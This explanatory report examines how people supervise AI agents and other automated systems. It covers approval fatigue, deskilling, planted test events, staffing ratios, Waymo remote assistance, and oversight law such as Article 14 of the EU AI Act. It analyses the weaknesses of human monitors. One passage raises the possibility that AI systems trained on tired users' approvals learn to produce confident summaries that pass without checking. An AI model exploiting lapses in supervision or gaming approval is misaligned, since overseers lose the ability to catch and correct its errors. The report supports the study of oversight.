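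The same researcher described an error that this graph would not reveal. One programming language numbers video frames from zero and another from one. An agent that switches between them can attach every label to the wrong frame, and the graph will still look plausible. A good cue makes some errors easy to notice, but a supervisor who relies on it may overlook others.

Steering can prevent errors that the user anticipates. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much to tell the agent. If they gave it only a goal, it had to work out the method and might make poor assumptions, but specifying every step meant doing much of the work they wanted to delegate. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but detailed ones made it more expensive to run.

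Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene effectively only if they know the agent's limits, can observe the relevant parts of its work and have real control over it. Their cases show why a stop button is not enough, but not how often supervisors fail. The main examples come from one laboratory, where researchers examined the results after running the agents instead of watching them continuously, so the report has less direct evidence on monitoring than on auditing.

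### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, makes the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". It extends Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use. When an agent takes over the work that exercises people's attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task, those who only approve its requests and skim its results gradually become worse at overseeing it.

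Mitchell and her co-authors add that training could reinforce the problem. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired user may approve a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it, and a system trained on such approvals may learn to produce more summaries like it. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and report no case of it.

Their direct evidence on agents is limited. It includes the study of experienced developers, which Passi co-wrote. Besides trusting the agent's plan, these developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and they became less familiar with the code they had to review. Other developers have written about how dull it is to supervise an agent. This suggests that people oversee agents poorly, but not that they have become worse at it. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is closer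 to a measure of decline, but it occurred within single sessions, and people might recover after a night's sleep.

The evidence for a lasting loss of ability comes mostly from other fields. The paper cites an observational study of doctors' skills after they had worked with AI in colonoscopy, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. It also relies on Endsley and Kiris's 1995 navigation experiment and on research into boredom among people who supervise several unmanned vehicles. The vehicle research is the closest to human-on-the-loop supervision, while the people in the essay experiment were not overseeing anything. The colonoscopy study is relevant because it concerns experts doing real work, but a doctor assisted by AI during an examination stays much more involved than the user of a coding agent.

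Most of this evidence concerns people who stopped doing a task themselves or did less of it. The available studies don't separate the effects of practicing less from the effects of overseeing. If people lose skills because they practice too little, employers could prevent the loss without giving up human oversight. For example, an accountant who watches an agent pay invoices might keep their skills by still handling some by hand each week. Extra practice would help much less if overseeing itself causes the loss.

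Mitchell and her co-authors respond to the objection, among others, that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Anthropic's experienced users changed how they supervised, and they interrupted more often than beginners. Nobody knows whether they also caught more dangerous actions, so this is weak evidence against a steady decline.

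Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. The paper answers that people need intact judgment to use them, and that explanations can increase misplaced trust. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results fit this answer, because their improved display did not change how well people found errors and seemed to make them more confident when they were wrong.

Mitchell and her co-authors think no one has shown that well-designed AI systems will make human oversight unnecessary, and they doubt that agents can ever be free of failures, because different users want different things. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the classifier was imperfect but far better than the testers at recognising dangerous commands. Machines may therefore take over much of the routine checking long before anyone can do without human judgment, and people would then get even less practice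 at checking.

The central claim, that overseeing agents causes lasting harm to people's judgment, is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require following the same developers for months, planting errors in their agents' work at intervals, and comparing them with similar developers who still write most of their own code. There is much stronger evidence that people often approve an agent's actions without checking them.

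## Measures that improve a supervisor's chances

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by handing most approvals to a classifier. Employers who want to keep a person in the job can instead try to make that person better at it. They can plant test events, return some of the work to the supervisor, give each supervisor fewer machines, or build machines that stop and signal for help.

### Planted test events

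If people miss dangerous events because the events are rare, an employer can add artificial ones. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software planted it. If so, the screener examines the image again without the planted item. Otherwise, staff search the bag.

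Planting fake errors is meant to improve noticing, and signal detection theory suggests how. If misses and false alarms are equally bad and one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the best criterion for the accountant with a d′ of 2 is so strict that the accountant catches almost no wrong payments. If the company adds fake wrong payments until they make up 2.9% of the total, the best criterion becomes less strict. The accountant then catches about 22% of wrong payments and raises about 29 false alarms per 10,000 correct ones. But this helps the accountant catch real wrong payments only if they are indistinguishable from the fakes.

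The 2.9% is the rate at a European airport that Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). Over four years, 728 screeners there saw about 1.2 million planted images. In the airport's covert tests, auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of them. Screeners who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests. A planted-image score one standard deviation above average went with almost 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

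Detection rates for planted images therefore reflect a real ability but overstate it, because screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. If an airport's screeners detect 90% of planted bombs, they will probably miss more than one real bomb in ten.

It is less clear that planting images makes people better at finding real threats. The screeners' hit rate on planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images. An average screener saw 345 planted images every six months, or about 2,760 over the four years. The images came from two libraries of about 1,000 each, which showed every item from four angles, so a long-serving screener would have seen the same knife several times. The study also had no comparison group that worked without planted images. The best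 evidence that more frequent targets help comes from laboratory experiments, where bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also produced more false alarms.

Screeners sometimes recognise a planted image because it looks artificial. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that this could undermine the method, because screeners might learn to spot the editing instead of the bomb. Airports can reduce the problem by removing the easiest images, or by preparing images of whole bags in advance and discarding those that look wrong.

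Instant feedback can also mislead screeners. When the software reports that it planted nothing, a screener may conclude that the bag is safe, when the report actually means that the suspicious object is real. OpenAI's staff may have made a similar mistake on 27 June, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and let the run continue. Covert tests help because they remind screeners that a real threat may turn up. They can also test how screeners search the bag, whereas a planted image tests only what they do up to the button press.

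An employer could plant fake dangerous actions in an AI agent's log, much as Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each tester's session. Scoring individual supervisors this way would be slow. At the airport, each screener had to see roughly 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people, and screeners had to see more as the images became too easy. A supervisor who received one fake action a week would need about two years to reach 100. The employer could pool the results to learn much sooner how well its supervisors perform as a group. It should also count false alarms, which the airport's system did not record in a usable form.

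### Periodic return of control

Making a complacent supervisor do the machine's job for a while might restore the habit of checking the machine. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation much like the one that first demonstrated complacency. People again had other tasks while an automated routine monitored the engines, this time for three half-hour sessions.

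Halfway through the second session, everyone in one group took over engine monitoring from the automated routine for ten minutes. In another group, only people who had been detecting too few of the routine's failures did so. For everyone else, the routine stayed on throughout. All groups detected failures poorly for the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual monitoring, both groups that had done it detected significantly more of the routine's failures than people whose routine had stayed on.

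*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report (Morrison, 1993), contains figures from an earlier experiment of the same design on 18 people who were not pilots. They detected about 35% of the failures before the spell of manual control and about 62% afterwards. It made little difference whether everyone took over or only the poor performers did. Experienced pilots also improved. The benefit faded with time, but in a further experiment a second manual spell in the third session kept detection higher.

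That is a large gain from ten minutes of work, although each group was small. It may also depend on how often malfunctions occurred. They were frequent enough to calculate a detection rate for every ten-minute block, so people were reminded several times during the manual spell that engines fail and what a failure looks like. In a plant with one fault a year, ten minutes at the controls would probably include none. Planting a fault or two in the manual spell might help.

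The kind of manual work matters too. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft in zero visibility. The pilots took longer to notice a failure in an axis of movement they were controlling by hand than in one under automatic control. Steering takes effort and may hide a fault, because the pilot corrects for it without realising. In the manual engine task, by contrast, people looked for malfunctions, as they also had to do when the automation was on. An employer should therefore return the checking to the supervisor, rather than just any part of the job.

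Temporarily returning control to the supervisor lowers detection during that time if the machine is better than the person. Suppose the routine detects 95% of malfunctions and the supervisor catches 35% of the rest, for a total of 96.75%. If a spell of manual control raises the supervisor's share to 62%, the total afterwards rises to 98.1%. But during the spell the person works alone and catches perhaps 75%, roughly what people in these experiments managed by hand. On these figures, a ten-minute spell does more harm than good unless its benefit lasts at least 160 minutes.

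The employer can avoid most of this loss by leaving the automation running in the background. An accountant could judge fifty invoices before seeing the agent's verdicts, and the company would still have the agent's check on each one. This would work less well for tasks that only one party can perform at a time, such as steering.

Frequent switching between manual and automated control also causes problems. In another of the Navy's experiments, people could have the tracking task automated for two minutes at a time. Their performance got worse as the number of switches rose, though the decline seemed smaller when they chose when to switch. These results were preliminary, but they fit the evidence that people need time to understand a situation they have just taken over. The safest time for a period of manual control is when little is happening.

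### Practice without automation

A ten-minute spell may revive attention, but it cannot replace years of experience. Supervisors who lose their skills through disuse, as Bainbridge warned, will understand less as well as notice less. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that employers should require regular practice without AI, as airlines require pilots to practise without autopilot. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that employers preserve skills, rotate people between jobs and train them to recognise fatigue.

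The evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors' examinations without AI changed after they began using it in other examinations.

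*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study that compared the three months before four Polish centres introduced AI with the three months after. In those periods, 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

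The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The two periods were at different times of year, detection may already have been declining, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The association remained after statistical adjustment for factors such as age and sex, but adjustment cannot remove unmeasured differences. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell by very different amounts across the four centres, but it fell in all of them, which makes a purely local cause less likely. Doctors found cancer in 6 patients in the earlier period and 8 in the later one, too few to show a trend.

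In a comment published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, according to Scimex, a science news service. *Augmentation or erosion?* more cautiously treats it as an early signal, which seems right, especially since a later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, which is a different measure from the one in the Polish study.

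| Phase | Less experienced doctors | Experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 31.9% | 28.3% |
| With AI | 39.5% | 26.7% |
| After AI was removed | 36.3% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate decline. Allowing only for chance, the experienced doctors' true final rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

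Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference in timing that could reconcile the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. People who usually have help may search less thoroughly without it, then recover once the help is permanently withdrawn. That would be a change of habit, which is easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

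Neither study tested practice as a remedy, but the Polish figures are a reason for caution about recommending it. In the three months after AI was introduced, the doctors still performed an average of 34 colonoscopies each without it, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the fall, mixing assisted and unassisted work did not prevent it. Longer stretches without AI might be more effective, but this is a guess based on two studies that differ in several other ways.

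Practice also has to resemble the emergency, as the crash of Air France flight 447 showed. An accountant who pays ten routine invoices every Friday will stay familiar with ordinary payments but may still not know what to do when a currency changes.

### Fewer machines per person

Supervisors with fewer machines can look at each one more often, know more about what it is doing and respond to it sooner, so reducing the number could improve every step of the chain. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple measure of how many machines one person can handle, called fan-out:

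fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. If each delivery robot runs for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one person can supervise 10/2 + 1 = 6 robots, a number called the fan-out. The supervisor helps each robot in turn while the other five work alone. After 12 minutes, the supervisor returns to the first robot, which has just finished its 10 minutes alone.

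Six is a maximum, possible only if the robots take turns perfectly and the supervisor never pauses. In practice, two robots may need help at once, and one must wait. The next table assumes that both times vary randomly around the same averages of 10 and 2 minutes (following exponential distributions) and that the supervisor handles requests in order of arrival.

| Robots per supervisor | Supervisor is busy when a robot needs help | Robot waits more than a minute |
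|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 21% |
| 4 | 47% | 33% |
| 6 | 72% | 58% |

With six robots, the supervisor is already busy when nearly three out of four requests arrive. If harm follows a minute after a robot needs help, the supervisor will start too late in 58% of cases, however well they understand the problem. With two robots, 10% of requests still wait too long. The safe number of robots therefore depends on how long a robot can wait without causing harm, which fan-out doesn't account for.

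Interaction time is also easy to underestimate. If the supervisor needs an extra minute to work out what a robot has been doing, interaction time rises from 2 minutes to 3, and fan-out falls from 6 to about 4.3.

Neglect time is even harder to measure for critical events. A robot that normally runs for 100 minutes has a fan-out of 51, but that figure covers only the help the robots routinely need. If an employer relies on it to assign 51 robots to one supervisor, and one robot goes wrong after 5 minutes while appearing to work, the supervisor is unlikely to be looking at it.

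Employers can also assign a supervisor too few machines. Someone who watches a single reliable machine, like Uber's operator in Tempe, may have too little to do. Assigning fewer machines helps most when a supervisor is overloaded, and it requires the employer to pay more supervisors.

### Driverless taxis that ask for help

A machine that stops before it asks for help puts the supervisor in the loop and removes much of the time pressure. At 35 mph, a car covers about 47 metres in 3 seconds. A car that has stopped in a safe place can wait for a minute or more while someone studies the scene. In the robot example, a wait of more than a minute would cause only a delay if the robot had stopped first.

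Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has remote assistants who give a vehicle information or advice while it continues to drive itself. The vehicle may, for example, send an assistant a specific question about what is in front of it. At least some of the assistants work in Novi, Michigan. Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026) reports that others work overseas, and that Senator Ed Markey fears hostile actors could take over an overseas centre and gain control of thousands of vehicles. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that a Senate investigation has raised further concerns about how such companies use remote assistants.

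Fan-out gives a rough idea of the staff such a service needs. Suppose 3,000 taxis each ask for help once an hour (an invented rate) and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them would take 25 hours of work every hour, enough to keep 25 assistants busy without a break. A team of 35 would have some slack and would cope with random peaks better than one person with six robots, because any free assistant can take the next request and thousands of independent requests tend to even out.

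Requests for help that share a cause can arrive all at once instead of being spread out over time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo vehicles blocking streets, and the company temporarily suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If a similar event made 1,000 taxis ask for help in the same minute, a team of 35 would need about 14 minutes to answer them all. The blocked streets also show that stopping is not always safe. A stopped car may pose no danger to its passengers but still delay an ambulance, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

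### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped to pick up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so state law required other drivers to stop. An unoccupied Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to do so. It sent an appropriate query and received an incorrect reply.

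The Waymo vehicle sent a remote assistant in Novi the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Three cars had already passed the bus, and a fourth passed before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo vehicle then drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear why the assistant answered "No". The other cars may have made it look as though the bus was not loading, or the assistant may have had a poor view or replied too quickly.

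Most of the accidents described earlier began with a machine's mistake that a person failed to correct. Here the machine was behaving safely, and the person's answer led it to do something dangerous. The vehicle was stationary and had sent the assistant a question, so the assistant had time to answer and did not need to notice a problem unprompted, but misunderstood the situation.

Better use of the answer might have prevented this. Suppose, using invented figures, that the vehicle estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After one "no", there would still be a 16% chance that the signals were active. A second "no" from someone who judged the scene independently would reduce this to about 0.4%. A wrong "yes" would only keep the taxi waiting until the bus moved off, but a wrong "no" could kill a child, so it makes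 sense to require more evidence before driving on.

Waymo could measure how often its remote assistants are wrong by mixing test events, made from recorded scenes, into their queue and comparing their replies with the known answers. The test events would look like any other request and would put nobody at risk. One wrong answer on a real request doesn't show the error rate, because nobody reports the correct ones.

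### When the machine does not ask

A system that stops and asks for help protects people only from the problems it detects. Austin's school district had reported that Waymo vehicles illegally passed its buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo responded in December 2025 with a recall that updated the software of 3,067 vehicles. The choice of a software update suggests that the main fault lay in how the vehicles handled buses, which better remote assistants would not have corrected. Incidents continued after the recall, including one on 25 March that the NTSB added to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

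If a vehicle detects 70% of the situations in which it needs help, and assistants answer correctly 95% of the time, together they handle about 67% of those situations safely. Perfect assistants would raise this only to 70%. In the other 30%, the vehicle drives on without requesting help, and an assistant answering requests from other vehicles has no reason to look at it.

Some events also develop too quickly for the machine to request human help, so safety in those cases depends on the machine. A Waymo vehicle that struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, had braked by itself. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant became involved only after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the vehicle to the kerb.

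Designers can set a machine to ask for help at a lower level of uncertainty, so that fewer problems go unreported, but this brings back the base-rate problem. If 999 of 1,000 vehicles that ask about a school bus have seen a parked one, an assistant will get used to answering "no" and may give the same answer when the bus is picking up children.

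## What laws and policies require of human oversight

Lawmakers mostly require that a supervisor exist and have certain powers. Employers often decide whether to test supervisors or limit how many machines each one watches. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already require some human involvement in AI-driven decisions, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025). Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific.

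### Article 14 clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. One example is software that rejects some job applicants by itself while a recruiter watches. An ordinary coding agent, or one that pays a company's invoices, would probably fall outside Article 14. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own safety laws and exempts military systems.

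The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the text in force since 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the Act's other requirements have been met. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider, usually the developer, builds these measures into the system or identifies them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

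Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Know that the software handles foreign qualifications badly, and see when rejections suddenly rise |
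| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score may be wrong |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 40 is a ranking and not a 40% chance of success |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt all rejections without losing any applications |

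The first three points concern noticing and understanding, and the last two concern acting. They match the chain from event to catch fairly well, but they leave out how much time the overseer has. A working stop button satisfies much of point (e), even if the harm usually happens before anyone could press it.

Paragraph 5 requires people in the loop for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If both people look at the same blurred photograph, they will often make the same mistake, so the second check adds less than it seems to. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where some of the gravest consequences of a false match arise.

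### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only one it names, although overseers may also be prone to others, such as confirmation bias or excessive distrust of algorithms. The legislative history doesn't explain this choice. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that a human in the loop cannot always correct a machine, but the Act's recitals no longer contain this explicit warning.

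The Act defines automation bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. This definition is broad enough to include automation complacency, which has different causes and remedies. For example, a recruiter who accepts a low score despite an excellent CV needs a reason to trust the CV, but if the recruiter never opens the list of rejections, they need a reason to check it.

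Awareness may do little about either problem. The drivers in the test-track experiments had received explicit instructions about their car's limits, and 28% still crashed. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the provider must enable awareness, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where workload and targets affect how people check. Enforcement is also difficult, because showing that a recruiter relied too much on the software requires knowing the right decision, and hiring decisions often have no clear right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it.

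### Who owes each duty, and from when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act places its duties mainly on the provider and none on the overseers. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. VDE, a German technology association, lists further duties for deployers, such as following the instructions for use and suspending the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

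None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in setting technical standards and appointing national authorities.

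Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Hiring software first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting Article 14, provided its design did not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The amendments left Article 14 unchanged but weakened a separate duty that covers all AI systems. Providers and deployers must now help their staff develop AI literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems must still choose competent overseers.

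### Guidance and the draft standard

The European Commission must still issue guidelines on applying Article 14. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address the prior question of which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they make clear that a system stays high-risk even if a person is involved. An employer, for example, cannot avoid the rules by having a recruiter click "confirm". Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), has published practical recommendations on oversight to help companies until European standards are ready.

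The most relevant European standard is still a draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's version, devotes its third part to human oversight. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. Once the EU has formally adopted a standard for the Act, companies that follow it can presume they meet the requirements it covers.

The draft's headings address several gaps in Article 14. One clause concerns the time available to react, and another concerns cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft separates continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from retrospective review, which suggests that, under the draft, overseeing a system "in use" does not always mean watching it live. It also has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it. The public enquiry on a separate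 international draft, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), ended in February 2026.

### Whether overseers must catch errors

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and it does not expressly require anyone to test them. A regulator could argue that oversight which misses most errors is not "effective" under paragraph 1, so the provider must have some evidence that its oversight works. A provider could reply that paragraph 4 requires it only to enable people to do certain things, whether or not they succeed. The provider's reading fits the detailed wording better, while the regulator's fits the purpose of the article.

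Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to test compliance. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that overseers have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they detect faulty outputs and override them correctly. The checklist needs few resources, but an auditor using it can approve oversight that doesn't work. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, every tester had a working way to reject the dangerous command, but only 13.6% used it.

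Empirical tests need specialists, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, since a software update or a change of staff could alter the result. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches by testing where the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always justify its choice afterwards.

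### Weapons and AI agents

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise this judgment beforehand, by deciding where, when and against which kinds of target to use the weapon. The directive therefore permits weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without a person approving each engagement, whether or not an operator can stop them.

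The directive also requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised weapons are exempt, including those that defend staffed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, such as missile attacks. Operators of these weapons have the least time to intervene, so real-time supervision is weakest. The exemption may be reasonable because waiting for approval could be fatal, but it also means that these weapons receive less scrutiny from senior officials.

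Testing the weapon is also different from testing whether its operators can correct it. Better testing of the Patriot would have saved the Tornado only if the crew had learned of the results or they had led to a design change.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents. It recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data in advance, then defining significant checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. It warns that people may trust an agent too much because it has been reliable. Requiring approval only at important points should reduce approval fatigue, but someone must be able to identify those points beforehand, and a series of small payments might cause harm without ever reaching one.

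| | Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | US weapons with autonomous functions | AI agents in organisations |
| Legal force | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding within the Defense Department | Voluntary |
| Human approval of individual actions | Only for remote biometric identification | Not for every engagement | At significant checkpoints |
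| Minimum catch rate | None | None | None |

### Green's argument against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasise that officials may depart from its advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

1. The policies permit governments to use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
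2. This protects the public only if the person can tell good advice from bad and override the bad.
3. Research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice and also override advice that was right.
4. The policies therefore do not provide the protection they promise.
5. The promise nevertheless makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable, so governments adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected.
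6. When harm follows, responsibility shifts from the agency and the supplier to the official who was supposed to catch the error.

The third step is too strong if it means that people everywhere lack the ability. Airport screeners, who had special training and regular feedback, found 79% of the prohibited items in covert tests. Most of the argument needs only the weaker claim that a government relying on oversight usually has no evidence that its own overseers can do the job.

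The fifth step is harder to establish because it depends on what a government would have done without the promise of oversight. An agency determined to save money might have bought the same software anyway. The EU's draft guidelines also prevent one kind of false reassurance, because a high-risk system remains high-risk when a person is added. Green's criticism applies more strongly to the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to involve a person just enough to avoid the restriction.

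Green would still allow people to take part in decisions, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. Most current policies instead put the burden of proof on critics, who have to show that oversight fails.

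### Moral crumple zones

Green's sixth step resembles the moral crumple zone, a term that also fits the Patriot's tactical director. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the reputation of a technological system at the expense of the nearest person. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped their task.

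Passi and Singh apply the idea to AI agents. When OpenAI launched an agent in ChatGPT in 2025, it told users, "you're always in control", because they could interrupt the agent at any time. Passi and Singh think such assurances risk leaving users blamed for failures they could not have foreseen. They want developers to make an agent's work easier to inspect, and deployers to give overseers enough time, expertise and authority. They also recommend independent reviews of incidents and access to the relevant records. Without these, an overseer may be unable to show that the display concealed the problem.

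The idea explains why blame can fall on the wrong person, but it doesn't prove that the operator was blameless. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the operator after a crash that her employer's decisions had also helped cause, but she had been watching a television show. A fair inquiry would examine what each party could have done at the time. An operator who had good information and enough time bears more responsibility than one who had neither.

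### What else oversight is for

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this and still want to keep oversight, because it has purposes besides catching errors. A legal overview in the 2025 seminar report by Langer and colleagues lists human autonomy and accountability among its possible aims, and also covers human review of contested decisions. A rejected applicant may reasonably want an answer from a person who can explain the decision and has the authority to change it.

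Letting people contest decisions also makes errors easier to find. Suppose the hiring software rejects 10,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. If 40 of those 100 appeal, along with 120 people who were correctly rejected, a quarter of the appeals are justified. A recruiter can find errors far more easily in these 160 cases than among all 10,000, where only 1% are wrong, and the applicants can supply facts that the software never had. But the other 60 wrongly rejected people don't appeal, perhaps because they don't know that software rejected them, so they get no help. Appeals also come after the decision, which is too late for a critical event such as a car crash.

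Oversight can also help organisations learn. If recruiters keep reversing the same kind of automated rejection, the provider knows what to repair. A record of these reversals is useful only if someone reads it. A low number of reversals may mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking its decisions.

These replies defend human involvement in general better than they defend Article 14. According to the same overview, Articles 14 and 26 concern the narrower task of reducing risks through human oversight while the system is in use. If overseers rarely reduce these risks, the value of appeals is a reason to strengthen appeals, but it doesn't make the overseers an effective safeguard.

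Imperfect review is often still better than none if it adds to other safeguards. Suppose an automatic check catches 80 of 100 harmful errors, and a person working independently would catch 40% of the rest. Together they leave 12 errors instead of 20. But if the company drops the automatic check because it now has a reviewer, and the reviewer catches 40% of all the errors, 60 remain. Uber did something similar when it switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and relied on the operator. Reviewers can also override correct decisions, so even added review isn't always an improvement.

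### A measured catch rate as a legal standard

Regulators could settle part of this dispute by requiring providers or deployers to measure how well oversight works. The seminar report suggests measuring how often overseers detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the oversight procedure, and how outcomes develop over time. Whether they follow the procedure is the easiest of these to record, but overseers can follow every step and still miss an error.

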